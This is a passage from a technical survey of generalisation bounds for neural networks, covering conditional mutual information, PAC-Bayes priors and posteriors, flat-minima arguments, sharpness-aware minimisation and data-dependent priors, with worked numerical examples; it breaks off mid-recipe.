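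Differential privacy also keeps CMI low. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Its CMI is at most ε²n/2, so the square-root bound limits the gap to ε.

### A prior that knows the pairs

Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, connect CMI to PAC-Bayes bounds through a prior that can depend on all 2n examples but not on which example of each pair the learner saw. An ordinary prior can't depend on the training set, because the proof switches the order of the averages over training sets and over the prior. Here the proof only needs to switch the order of the averages over the prior and over the coin flips that choose an example from each pair. This works because a prior built from the unordered pairs doesn't depend on the flips.

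For fixed pairs, the best such prior is the average of the posteriors over all 2^n outcomes of the flips. The expected KL divergence still splits into mutual information and a mismatch term. The mismatch term is zero for this prior, so the expected KL divergence equals CMI, and any other prior of this kind gives a larger value. Deterministic learners are no longer a problem, because for given pairs they have at most 2^n possible outputs. With a prior that spreads its probability evenly over those outputs, the KL divergence is at most n ln 2 nats.

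Catoni and Jean-Yves Audibert had already used priors of this kind in the 2000s, without the link to CMI. A prior trained on part of the data, by contrast, is built from fewer examples, all of which the learner also had. Although the KL divergence depends on imaginary ghost examples, Grünwald and colleagues show that it sometimes has a usable upper limit. For a suitable learner on a class of VC dimension d, this limit is d ln(2n).

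Their main result is that the complexity term can shrink at the faster rate of KL/n, instead of its square root, if a model's excess loss fluctuates little whenever it is small on average. The constants are large, however. *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI* (Hellström and Durisi, 2022) compares bounds for a KL divergence of 1 nat, 1,000 examples and 99% confidence, without this condition on the fluctuations. The high-probability bound of Grünwald and colleagues limits the generalisation gap to 2.89, which is vacuous, while Hellström and Durisi's square-root bound limits it to 0.13.

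### Predictions and losses instead of weights

The proof depends on the weights only through the losses on the 2n examples. Anything else the weights reveal about the flips, such as digits of the weights that never affect a prediction, loosens the bound unnecessarily. Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021), in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, therefore measured the information in the model's predictions on those examples. Hellström and Durisi measured the information in the losses. Weights determine predictions, and predictions determine losses when the labels are known, so neither step can increase the information.

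The predictions on both halves of the supersample are necessary. If a learner memorises its training examples and predicts the same label for everything else, its predictions on the ghost examples are constant and reveal nothing about the flips, yet its generalisation gap may be large.

Both papers also treat one pair at a time. Let I_i be the information that the two losses on pair i hold about that pair's flip, for known pairs. Then

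|average gap| ≤ the average over i of sqrt( 2 I_i ).

Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that measuring the information about larger groups of flips can only loosen the bound. The tightest version measures the information about one flip at a time, and it is also the easiest to compute because it involves only two predictions and that flip.

Hellström and Durisi also proved a binary-KL form. A fresh coin picks the training example or the ghost example of a pair with equal chance, so the expected loss on the picked examples is midway between training error and true error. With average errors L_S and L_D, this gives

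kl( L_S, (L_S + L_D)/2 ) ≤ the average of I_i.

If the training error is always zero, a simpler bound holds:

L_D ≤ (average of I_i) / ln 2.

The bound is exact for a classifier that always fits its training data and gets each ghost example wrong with probability e. If both losses in a pair are 0, they reveal nothing about the flip. If one of them is 1, that example must be the ghost, which reveals the flip. The pair therefore reveals e bits on average, and the bound equals e, the true error. The table compares the bounds for this classifier, including a linear bound that divides the information by about 0.37.

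| True error | Information per pair | Zero-training-error bound | Binary KL | Linear | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.007 nats | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 11.8% |
| 5% | 0.035 nats | 5.0% | 6.8% | 9.5% | 26.3% |
| 20% | 0.139 nats | 20.0% | 25.9% | 37.9% | 52.7% |
| 50% | 0.347 nats | 50.0% | 58.6% | 94.9% | 83.3% |

The last row shows a network that has memorised random yes-or-no labels. A bound for the whole model class must be trivial for this network, but the zero-training-error bound is exact and the binary-KL bound is less than nine points too high. If even one run leaves a training error, the zero-training-error bound no longer applies, but the binary-KL bound barely changes.

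### Fours against nines

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested their prediction-based bound on MNIST images of the digits 4 and 9. They trained a convolutional network with about 200,000 parameters for 200 passes through the data, using a fixed random seed to make training deterministic. Every weight-based bound is infinite or trivial in this setting, but their bound was non-vacuous even with 75 training examples. Making each layer four times as wide, which raised the parameter count to about 3 million, hardly changed the results. With 4,000 examples, the wide network had a generalisation gap of 1%, and the bound was close to that.

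They also took a ResNet-50, a large image network already trained on another data set, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Across sample sizes the bound was about three times the gap. With 20,000 examples the gap was 5% and the bound 16%.

To compare the prediction-based bound with a weight-based one, Harutyunyan and colleagues switched to SGLD, which adds noise to every training step, and used the bound by Negrea and colleagues. After one pass on CIFAR-10, the generalisation gap was about 2 points, the prediction-based bound about 10 and the weight-based bound about 45. On the digits, the weight-based bound was better for the first 12 passes but then climbed to very high values, while the prediction-based bound settled near the gap. The prediction-based bound was large in the early passes, even though the gap was tiny. They compare this to attacks that identify training examples from a model's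 predictions, which sometimes succeed on models that generalise well.

Hellström and Durisi repeated the digit experiment with 75, 250, 1,000 and 4,000 training examples. At the three smaller sizes, every network reached zero training error, and the bound that requires zero training error was the tightest. At 4,000, some networks made training mistakes, so this bound no longer applied. The binary-KL form was clearly tighter than the square-root form at all four sizes and on CIFAR-10. When they replaced half or all of the digit labels with random ones, the bounds still gave reasonable estimates of the test error.

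A practitioner could not use these numbers as guarantees in place of a test set. Hellström and Durisi trained 150 networks for each sample size in the digit experiment, using 30 sets of flips for each of five supersamples. A run with 4,000 training examples also needs 4,000 labelled ghost examples, and the error on those already bounds the true error of a single network to within about 1.9 points at 95% confidence. The bounds are more interesting as an explanation of why the gap is small, but the closer the measured quantity gets to the losses, the less it explains. In the table's example, the information in the losses is the true error expressed in bits.

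### One example at a time

Bounds based on single examples are the tightest available for the average gap, but they have no PAC-Bayes version in the ordinary setting without pairs. Such a version would depend on how much the weights reveal about one training example Z_i when the others are unknown, and *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* (Harutyunyan, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2022) proves that no such bound can exist.

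The idea resembles a parity check. If someone flips two coins and reveals only whether they match, an observer learns nothing about either coin alone but a good deal about the two together. In the proof, the examples are strings of d bits, all equally likely, and the "weights" are a way of dividing all 2^d strings into groups of n. The learner makes its training set one group and divides the remaining strings at random. The loss on a string is 1 if the strings in its group contain an odd number of ones in total, and 0 if the number is even.

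All n training examples are in the same group, so they share the same loss, and the training error is either 0 or 1. About half of the other groups are odd, so the true error is close to 1/2. The average gap is zero because the cases with training error 0 and training error 1 cancel. But with probability at least one half, the true and training errors differ by at least 25 percentage points.

The weights nevertheless hold no information about any single training example Z_i, because every string belongs to some group in every division and nothing marks the training group. A bound that depended only on the mutual information between the weights and each Z_i would therefore have to give the same guarantee as for a learner that ignores the data. Replacing mutual information with another measure of dependence doesn't help, because every such measure is zero when the weights and the example are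 independent.

Someone who knows one training example can work out all the others in its group, so the information about two examples together is large. Harutyunyan and colleagues show that pairs of training examples do give bounds on the average squared generalisation gap, and that these imply PAC-Bayes bounds, though not tight ones.

The construction also reverses the usual ranking of CMI and mutual information. Someone who knows the whole supersample can recover all the flips by checking which selection of n examples forms a group. The information about each flip is therefore close to its maximum, although the information about each example is zero.

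### Blocks of examples

Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026), in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, studied the cases between one example and the full training set. ("MAC", for "mean approximately correct", is Grünwald and colleagues' name for PAC-Bayes bounds on the average gap.) They split the training set into J equal blocks. For block j, they take the distribution of the weights given only the examples in that block, averaged over all the other examples, and measure its KL divergence from a fixed prior P. For losses between 0 and 1, they prove

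kl( average L_S, average L_D ) ≤ (1/n) × the sum over blocks of the expected KL divergence.

One block gives the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound on average, and n blocks give a single-example bound. Unlike earlier single-example bounds, this one allows any fixed prior P, not just the oracle prior, which nobody can compute. For each block, the expected KL divergence equals the information the weights hold about that block plus the divergence of the average posterior from P. The second term is larger for a poor prior, and the sum over blocks includes it J times, so the best block size depends on the choice of prior.

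Frey and colleagues illustrate the method by estimating the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 by the plain sample average. The ordinary bound is infinite for every prior, because the algorithm is deterministic. Take n = 1,000 and a loss between 0 and 1, and use Pinsker's inequality to turn the result into a limit on the gap. With the oracle prior, two blocks already give a total of 0.69 nats and a limit of 1.9 points, and 1,000 blocks give 0.50 nats and 1.6 points. With a prior of variance 1 around the true mean, the mismatch costs 2.95 nats per block:

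| Blocks | Total with oracle prior | Total with wide prior | Limit on gap, wide prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | infinite | none |
| 2 | 0.69 nats | 6.6 nats | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 0.53 nats | 30 nats | 12.3 points |
| 1,000 | 0.50 nats | 2,955 nats | 122 points |

So two large blocks are best when the prior is poor, and single examples are best when it is ideal.

These guarantees hold only on average. Frey and colleagues show that, in general, no high-probability version can both depend on the failure probability δ only through ln(1/δ) and shrink faster than 1/ln n whenever the average version shrinks like 1/√n. The earlier impossibility proof covered only blocks of one example.

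### Thresholds

The threshold classifier was the first serious problem for information-based bounds, which fail on it even though it is one of the easiest learning problems. Steinke and Zakynthinou cite a 2018 result by Bassily, Moran and others. For any learner that outputs a threshold consistent with its training data, there is a data distribution for which the mutual information between the output and the training data is at least of order ln ln N / n². Here N is the number of possible positions on the line and n is the number of training examples. This lower bound grows without limit as N does, although the learner's true error stays small.

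The lower limit grows extremely slowly with N. For 64-bit numbers, ln ln N is 3.8, so at n = 1,000 the limit is a few millionths of a nat, up to a constant. The theorem shows that no bound on the information can hold for every domain, but it doesn't show that the information is large for numbers stored on a computer. Natural learners hold much more information than the limit. If the examples are spread evenly over the 64-bit numbers, a cut-off at the smallest "yes" example holds about 38 nats of information on them, and Xu and Raginsky's bound on the gap is 14 points.

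Livni and Moran's theorem, from the section on the KL term, is stronger because it also covers noisy algorithms. As Grünwald and colleagues state it, on some data distribution either the KL divergence is arbitrarily large or the true error exceeds 1/4, even for a prior chosen with full knowledge of D. Richer classes such as linear classifiers and neural networks contain thresholds, so the problem carries over to them.

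The two theorems don't limit CMI because both rely on how much information it takes to describe where on the line the cut-off is. Someone who knows the pairs already knows all the candidate positions and only needs to learn which one the learner used, so the smallest-"yes" learner has a CMI of at most two bits on any domain. The learner that hides its data in the last digits still has a huge CMI, but the CMI of its predictions is much smaller. Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that for any algorithm whose models have VC dimension d, the predictions on the supersample hold at most about d ln(2en/d) nats of information about the flips. For thresholds and n = 1,000 this is 8.6 nats, which limits the average gap to 13 points.

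### Convex problems in many dimensions

CMI fails in turn on stochastic convex optimisation, another well-understood problem in learning theory. The weights lie in a ball of radius 1, and the loss on each example is a convex function of the weights with a slope of at most 1. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. Suitable gradient methods reach an expected loss within about 1/√n of the best possible, in any number of dimensions.

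A simple example shows what goes wrong. Let each example z be a vector of d random coordinates, each 1/√d or −1/√d, so that z has length 1. Let the loss be (1 − w·z)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. Gradient descent from zero moves towards the average of the training examples, so suppose w is that average scaled to length 1. Then w·z averages 1/√n on the training examples and zero on new examples. The gap between training and test loss is therefore 1/(2√n), or 0.005 for n = 10,000.

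In each pair from the supersample, the training example's product with the average is larger by 1/n than the ghost example's, because the training example helped to form w. The random variation in this difference is about sqrt(2/(nd)). With d = 100n, the difference is about seven standard deviations, so the weights reveal nearly every flip. CMI is therefore close to n ln 2, and its bound is 118 points, compared with a true gap of half a point. Measuring the losses doesn't help, because the product w·z that reveals the flip also determines the loss.

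Several papers have shown that this applies to more than one algorithm. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2023) proves that mutual information, CMI and PAC-Bayes bounds all fail to give the known rate for gradient descent. Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights in the proof, a common remedy, doesn't restore that rate. *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Roi Livni, 2023) shows that any algorithm that solves stochastic convex optimization problems accurately must have mutual information that grows with the dimension.

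Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues settled the question for CMI in 2024, in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*. They proved that for every learner that comes within ε of the best expected loss, there is a problem on which its CMI is at least of order 1/ε². The number of examples needed for that accuracy is of the same order. On such a problem, a learner that uses its data efficiently must therefore reveal a constant fraction of the flips, and the CMI bound on its gap doesn't shrink as n grows. They also constructed an adversary that identifies a substantial share of the training examples from the learned weights.

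Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi replied in 2025 with *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*. They bound the gap using a compressed copy of the weights, which they make by projecting the weights onto a small number of random directions and rounding the result. This discards most of what the weights reveal about the flips. The bound contains the copy's CMI and a term for the difference between the copy's gap and the original's.

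In the example above, the random projection preserves w·z on average, so a small copy can have nearly the same gap. A copy of 25 numbers with 4 bits each holds at most 100 bits, or 69 nats. With n = 10,000, that gives a limit of 11.8 points before the allowance, compared with 118 for the full weights. If the size of the copy stays fixed, this part of the bound shrinks like 1/√n in any dimension. Sefidgaran and colleagues prove that their bound shrinks at this rate on the problems that Livni, and later Attias and colleagues, used to show the limits of bounds based on mutual information and CMI.

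They also prove that for every learning algorithm there is a companion algorithm that doesn't memorise its training data and has a comparable generalisation gap. They conclude that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation. Their bound doesn't make the original algorithm's weights any more private, so an adversary who has those weights can still pick out the training examples.

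## Gaussian posteriors centred on trained weights

Ordinary training produces a single weight vector, and a posterior concentrated on one vector has infinite KL divergence from any smooth prior. The usual remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the trained weights. The posterior is then a Gaussian centred on them, and its KL divergence from a Gaussian prior has an explicit formula.

### The formula for two Gaussians

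Let the prior have centre w₀ and variance p in each of d weights, and let the posterior have centre w and variance s in each. Then

KL(Q||P) = ½ [ |w − w₀|²/p + d( s/p − 1 − ln(s/p) ) ].

The first term is the penalty for moving away from the prior's centre, and the second is the penalty for having a different width. If s = p, the second term is zero, so the number of weights no longer appears and only |w − w₀|²/(2p) remains.

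Suppose a network has a million weights, its trained weights lie at a squared distance of 100 from the prior's centre, and there are n = 60,000 training examples. If the prior and posterior both have variance 0.01 per weight, the KL divergence is 100/0.02 = 5,000 nats, which gave the 15.4% certificate earlier. If both have variance 0.0001, the KL divergence is 500,000 nats. The square-root term is then 2.04, and the bound is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

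The divergence stays large for a narrow posterior even with the best prior variance. For a given s, the best prior variance is p = s + |w − w₀|²/d, which makes the divergence (d/2) ln(1 + |w − w₀|²/(ds)). That is 4,975 nats for s = 0.01 and about 347,000 for s = 0.0001.

Adding noise of variance 0.01 to each of a million weights moves the weights a distance of about 100, while the trained weights are only 10 from the prior's centre. The network can still perform well after this only if the loss hardly changes in most directions.

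Giving each weight its own posterior variance s_i leads to

KL(Q||P) = ½ Σ_i [ (w_i − w₀_i)²/p + s_i/p − 1 − ln(s_i/p) ].

A weight whose posterior keeps the prior's variance adds only its distance term to the KL divergence. Reducing the posterior standard deviation to a tenth of the prior's adds another 1.8 nats per weight, so doing this for a thousand weights adds about 1,800 nats and doing it for all million adds 1.8 million.

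### Noise against curvature

Wider noise lowers the KL divergence but damages the network's predictions. To see how much, suppose that the loss is smooth and that training has reached a minimum. Near w, the training error rises by about ½h_i x² when weight i moves by x, where h_i is the curvature of the loss in that weight. Independent noise makes the cross terms between weights average to zero, so

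L_S(Q) ≈ L_S(w) + ½ Σ_i h_i s_i.

Suppose the curvatures in the million-weight example sum to 10, the trained network makes no training errors, and the prior and posterior have the same variance. The table gives the binary-KL certificate at 95% confidence.

| Shared variance | KL divergence | Training error with noise | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 nats | 50% | 56.5% |
| 0.02 | 2,500 nats | 10% | 20.8% |
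| 0.01 | 5,000 nats | 5% | 18.9% |
| 0.005 | 10,000 nats | 2.5% | 22.3% |
| 0.001 | 50,000 nats | 0.5% | 58.0% |
| 0.0001 | 500,000 nats | 0.05% | 99.98% |

Separate variances do better. The linear bound adds L_S(Q) and KL(Q||P)/λ, and the part that depends on s_i is

½ h_i s_i + (1/(2λ)) ( s_i/p − ln s_i ).

Setting its derivative to zero gives 1/s_i = λh_i + 1/p, so the best variance for each weight is

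s_i = 1/(λh_i + 1/p).

If the curvature is zero, the weight keeps the prior's variance p. If it is large, the variance is close to 1/(λh_i), however wide the prior is. Substituting this back into the KL formula gives the cost of each weight, apart from its distance term:

½ [ ln(1 + λh_i p) − λh_i p/(1 + λh_i p) ].

This formula explains why flat minima require less information. A weight requires 0.00002 nats when λh_i p = 0.01, 0.74 nats when it is 10, and 2.95 nats when it is 1,000. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber made the same argument in 1997, when they argued that weights at a flat minimum have a shorter description because they can be written to fewer decimal places than weights at a sharp one.

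Suppose that in the example all the curvature belongs to 1,000 weights, each with h = 0.01. With p = 0.01 and λ = 100,000, those weights get a variance of about 0.0009 and together add 744 nats to the KL divergence. The noise now raises the training error by 0.45 points instead of 5, and the certificate falls from 18.9% to 10.9%. In a sharper network with 10,000 such weights, the KL contribution and the rise in training error would both be ten times as large, at 7,440 nats and 4.5 points.

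The centre of the posterior can also move. Its best position for weight i is the average of the trained value and the prior's centre, weighted by λh_i and 1/p respectively, so if the loss has no curvature along a weight, the posterior's centre for that weight returns to the prior's centre. In the example this would remove most of the 5,000 nats due to distance if the quadratic approximation held that far from the minimum, but it usually doesn't.

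When the effect of one weight on the loss depends on another weight, independent noise gives a larger KL divergence than correlated noise. Suppose that only the sum of two weights affects the loss, which is ½h(x + y)², and that λhp = 1,000. Independent noise has to be small in both weights, which adds 5.9 nats to the KL divergence. Correlated noise adds only 3.3 nats because it can be wide along the direction that leaves the sum unchanged.

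Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, object that most analyses give every weight the same noise, which rarely fits the geometry of trained networks. They replace the curvature with a sensitivity matrix, which measures how far the network's outputs move when its weights change. For each layer, they then find the noise that minimises the KL divergence while keeping the outputs within a set margin at least half the time. The resulting bounds depend on weight norms and are at least comparable to earlier norm-based bounds.

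### Information in the weights

The trade-off between training error and KL divergence also arises from a different starting point. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, began with the log loss on the training labels and split it into several parts. One part enters with a minus sign: the information about the labels that the weights store beyond what the data distribution explains. A network can therefore lower its loss by memorising labels. To offset this, they added a penalty:

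n L_S(Q) + β I(W;S).

Xu and Raginsky replaced the mutual information in a similar objective with the KL divergence from a fixed prior. Making the same replacement here and dividing by n gives the linear PAC-Bayes bound with λ = n/β, up to constants.

Memorising a random label drawn from ten classes takes ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats of information and lowers the total log loss by the same amount. Memorising therefore lowers the training objective only when β is below 1. Achille and Soatto trained several architectures on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, and all of them switched sharply from fitting the labels to ignoring them at a β close to 1. With the true labels, the network fitted the data without overfitting over a wide range of β above 1. Fitting fully random labels took about 3 nats more per example than fitting the true ones, which is the same order of magnitude as the 2.30 nats in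 a label.

Their measure can't give a certificate, however. They used noise proportional to the size of each weight and a prior with density proportional to 1/|w|. That prior has infinite total mass, so the KL divergence includes an arbitrary constant. The constant cancels when two networks are compared, so comparisons are still meaningful. In this set-up they proved that weights at flat minima hold little information about the training data, with an upper bound that grows with the logarithm of the total curvature. They noted that weights holding little information need not be at a flat minimum.

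In *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) define the information in the weights, for a given prior and β, as the KL divergence between the posterior that minimises the objective and the prior. It can be computed from a single training set, and lowering β raises it, because the posterior then has to fit the data more closely. But its value depends on the choice of prior. They also note that the description length of millions of weights is usually much larger than that of the labels, so they study how the information changes with β rather than its absolute size.

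### Langford and Caruana's sensitivity search

Langford and Caruana were the first to use noisy weights to compute a numerical bound for a neural network, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (2001). They started from a trained network and searched, one weight at a time, for the noise variance that lowered training accuracy by a target amount, such as one or five percentage points. Adding noise to all the weights at once lowered accuracy by more than the target, so they reduced all the variances by a common factor until the drop matched the target. Their prior was a Gaussian centred at zero, with one shared variance that they picked from a list fixed in advance.

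The curvature calculation gives some support to this search. For weights with high curvature, the best noise on each weight raises the training error by about the same amount, 1/(2λ), and a search with a fixed target also equalises the increase.

They tested the method on networks with two hidden units. One task was artificial, with 100 training examples and 25 inputs, only one of which was informative about the label. The other used 200 examples from a census data set. The bounds were non-vacuous and two to three orders of magnitude lower than those from the best available theorem for ordinary networks. The noise raised the true error on the artificial task by less than the five points suggested by its effect on training accuracy, and on the census data by about half a point.

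Langford and Caruana also asked whether they could use the bound to decide when to stop training. It was lowest after about 12,000 presentations of training examples on both tasks, while the true error was lowest at about 6,000 on the artificial task and 18,000 on the census data. They called the bound a weak predictor, which seems fair.

### Optimising the bound on MNIST

Searching one weight at a time fails in a large network, because most single weights have a negligible effect on the training error even when large groups of them matter. Dziugaite and Roy replaced the search with gradient descent on the bound itself. They first trained their networks in the usual way on the two-class digit task from the first section, with 55,000 MNIST images. They then adjusted the centre w, all the variances s and the prior variance p together to minimise

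(average log loss of the noisy network) + sqrt(B/2), where

B = [ KL(Q||P) + 2 ln(100 ln(0.1/p)) + ln(π²n/(6δ)) ] / (n − 1).

Gradient descent needs a smooth function, so the procedure replaces the error rate with the log loss, scaled so that it is never below the error rate. At each step the procedure draws fresh noise, adds it to the weights and follows the gradient.

The middle term of B accounts for choosing the prior variance p after seeing the data. The permitted values are 0.1·exp(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3, …, about 1% apart, and the j-th gets a fraction 6/(π²j²) of the failure probability δ. At p = 0.0025, where the optimisation starts, j is about 370 and the choice adds about 12 nats. Dziugaite and Roy let p vary continuously during the optimisation, then rounded it to a permitted value.

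The training error of the noisy network cannot be computed exactly, because it is an average over infinitely many weight vectors. It was estimated from 150,000 random draws, and a Chernoff bound allowed for the sampling error, which added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. The result was then used in the binary-KL bound. The final certificates hold with probability at least 96.5%, since the PAC-Bayes bound fails with probability at most 2.5% and the estimate with probability at most 1%.

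| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, trained network | Training error, noisy network | Test error, noisy network | KL divergence | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 nats | 16.1% |
| 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 5,977 nats | 17.9% |
| 300, 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 5,791 nats | 17.0% |
| 1,200, 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8,558 nats | 22.3% |
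| 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 11.2% | 50.3% | 201,131 nats | vacuous |

The certificates for true labels are about five to six times the noisy network's test error, but they hold for networks with many more weights than training examples, and they grow slowly with network size. Increasing the number of weights from 326,000 to 2.4 million raised the KL divergence by less than 50%.

The KL column is easier to interpret next to the information in the labels. The 55,000 yes-or-no labels contain at most about 38,000 nats, and the network with 471,000 weights got nearly all of them right with a divergence of 5,144 nats, so the description of the weights is much shorter than that of the labels. With random labels, the divergence was more than five times the label information, and the square-root term alone was 135 percentage points. The best posterior for random labels would have been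 the prior itself, with an error of 50% and a divergence of zero, but the optimisation got stuck long before reaching it.

For networks trained on true labels, the trained weights stayed well inside the region covered by the Gaussian posterior. None of 10,000 random draws from the posterior was closer to its centre than those weights were. The bound for these networks therefore applies to a region that ordinary training had already found.

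### Where the prior's centre comes from

Dziugaite and Roy centre their prior on the random weights from which training started. This is valid because those weights don't depend on the training data, and it gave much better bounds than centring the prior at zero.

Symmetry is the reason given for centring the prior on the random starting weights instead of zero. Reordering the hidden units of a network changes the weight vector but not the function. A layer of 600 units has 600! orderings, and a prior centred on zero gives them all equal probability, so the KL divergence includes a penalty for specifying one of them. The random starting weights already fix an ordering, and training probably doesn't change it. Averaging the posterior over all orderings would also remove the penalty, but it would lower the divergence by at most ln 600!, about 3,240 nats, and nobody knows how to compute the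 result.

The starting weights also affect the bound through their distance from the prior's centre. Dziugaite and Roy drew them with a standard deviation of 0.04, truncated at two standard deviations. In the network with 471,000 weights, their squared length is about 580. If the prior were centred at zero with variance 0.0025, that length alone would add more than 100,000 nats to the KL divergence, unless the optimisation pulled the weights back towards zero. A prior trained on some of the examples can be centred even closer to the final weights than one centred on the starting weights.

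### Rescaling a network

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a serious objection to explanations of generalisation that rely on flatness in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit by a positive factor and dividing the weights out of it by the same factor changes the curvature of the loss but leaves the network's function unchanged.

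Suppose a network with one hidden unit outputs w₁w₂x for a positive input x when w₁ is positive, and its loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². At w₁ = w₂ = 1, the curvature is 1 in each weight. At w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, the network computes the same function, but the curvature is 0.01 in the first weight and 100 in the second. Increasing w₁ further while keeping the product fixed makes the curvature in the second weight arbitrarily large. Both networks make identical predictions and so have the same true error, which means a measure of flatness that differs between them can't by itself explain generalisation.

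The usual reply, also given in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018), is that KL divergence doesn't change under a change of variables. If the same invertible map transforms both the prior and the posterior, their densities change by the same factor at each point, so their ratio stays the same. The formula above has this property because it depends on curvature only through λh_i p. Multiplying a weight by 10 divides its curvature by 100 and multiplies its prior variance by 100, which leaves this product unchanged.

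This works only if the prior changes too, but in practice the prior is a Gaussian fixed in advance with the same variance for every weight. In the example, suppose the prior is centred on zero with variance 1 and the posterior noise has variance 0.01. The KL divergence is then 4.6 nats before rescaling, 54.1 after rescaling only the posterior, and 4.6 after rescaling both. The reply is therefore right about the theorem, which holds for every parametrisation, but not about the values people compute with a fixed prior.

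*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) uses the same freedom to improve the bound. A rescaled posterior has the same training error and true error as the original, and a PAC-Bayes bound holds for all posteriors at once, so we can use the rescaling that gives the smallest KL divergence. For a hidden unit with as many incoming as outgoing weights, the best factor makes the expected sum of squares of the incoming weights equal to that of the outgoing weights. In the example this factor is 1/10, which brings the divergence back from 54.1 to 4.6 nats.

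In a larger network the units interact, because the weights out of one unit are the weights into the next. Rouchouse and colleagues proved that the best set of factors is unique and that adjusting one unit at a time converges to it. They tested the method on fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and on a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million. The KL divergence typically fell to about a quarter of its original value and the bounds to about half of theirs, and some vacuous bounds became non-vacuous.

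They also proved that comparing the distributions after merging all rescaled copies of a network would give a divergence no larger than the original, but they found no practical way to compute it. Their algorithm requires a prior centred at zero, so it can't directly use the better centre that Dziugaite and Roy found.

### Flat models that fail and sharp ones that don't

A PAC-Bayes bound does not imply that flatter models generalise better. Flatness affects the bound through the noise terms, but the bound also depends on the training error and the distance from the prior. With a prior variance of 0.01, moving one weight 0.5 from its prior mean adds 12.5 nats to the KL divergence, more than four times the noise term for a weight with λh_i p = 1,000. A high certificate also does not imply that the true error is high. Sharp models that generalise are therefore consistent with the bound, and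 *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks on which both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly.

*A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) points out that the usual argument for flat minima assumes the test loss is a copy of the training loss shifted sideways, so that a small shift hurts a sharp minimum more. If the two surfaces differ in other ways, a flat minimum can have the larger generalisation gap. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Maksym Andriushchenko and others in which even sharpness measures unaffected by rescaling the weights did not track generalisation. The PAC-Bayes argument doesn't need the sideways shift, but it needs the KL divergence to be small compared with n, which a flat minimum doesn't guarantee.

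### What sharpness-aware training took from the bound

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, used a PAC-Bayes bound to motivate a training method. They add Gaussian noise to the weights, choose a prior variance from a list and then replace the average loss under noise with the worst loss in a ball of radius ρ around w. Assuming that noise at w doesn't lower the true error, they obtain

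L_D(w) ≤ (largest L_S(w + ε) with |ε| ≤ ρ) + a penalty that grows with |w|²/ρ².

The method, SAM, keeps the worst-case term and replaces the penalty with ordinary weight decay, a constant times |w|². At each step it computes the gradient on a batch, moves a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This doubles the computation per step, so Foret and colleagues let the baselines train for twice as many epochs. SAM cut the test error of a wide residual network from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100.

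SAM's bound is vacuous at the paper's settings. For a million weights, |w|² = 100, n = 60,000 and the default ρ of 0.05, the penalty is about 13, or 1,300 percentage points. A radius of 0.05 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.00005 in each weight, compared with 0.1 in the 5,000-nat example. SAM's idea of penalising the loss in a neighbourhood of the weights comes from the theory, but the evidence for it comes from test sets.

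A follow-up, *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025), derives a bound that contains the largest curvature in any direction multiplied by dσ²/2, where σ² is the noise variance. The actual rise in training error depends on the sum of the curvatures. In the example with 1,000 curved weights, that sum is 10, while a million times the largest curvature is 10,000, so the bound overstates the rise a thousandfold.

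The success of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) isn't clean evidence that flatness causes generalisation. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) studies two-layer ReLU networks and proves that in some settings the flattest models generalise. In other settings, some of the flattest models don't generalise, and algorithms that minimise sharpness also fail. In a third group of settings, some of the flattest models don't generalise but the algorithms still find models that do, so something besides sharpness must decide which of the flat models training reaches.

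## Priors learned from part of the data

A Gaussian prior gives a small KL divergence only if its centre is close to the trained weights, and random starting weights are rarely close enough. In 2007 Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor proposed using some of the training examples to find a better centre.

### The recipe

1. Split the n training examples into a subset S₁ of m examples and a remainder S₂ of n − m.
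2. Train a network on S₁ and centre the prior P on its weights.
3. Train the posterior Q on all n examples, usually starting from the prior.
4. Compute the bound on S₂ alone, both for the training error and for the division by the number of examples.

In the binary-KL form the result is

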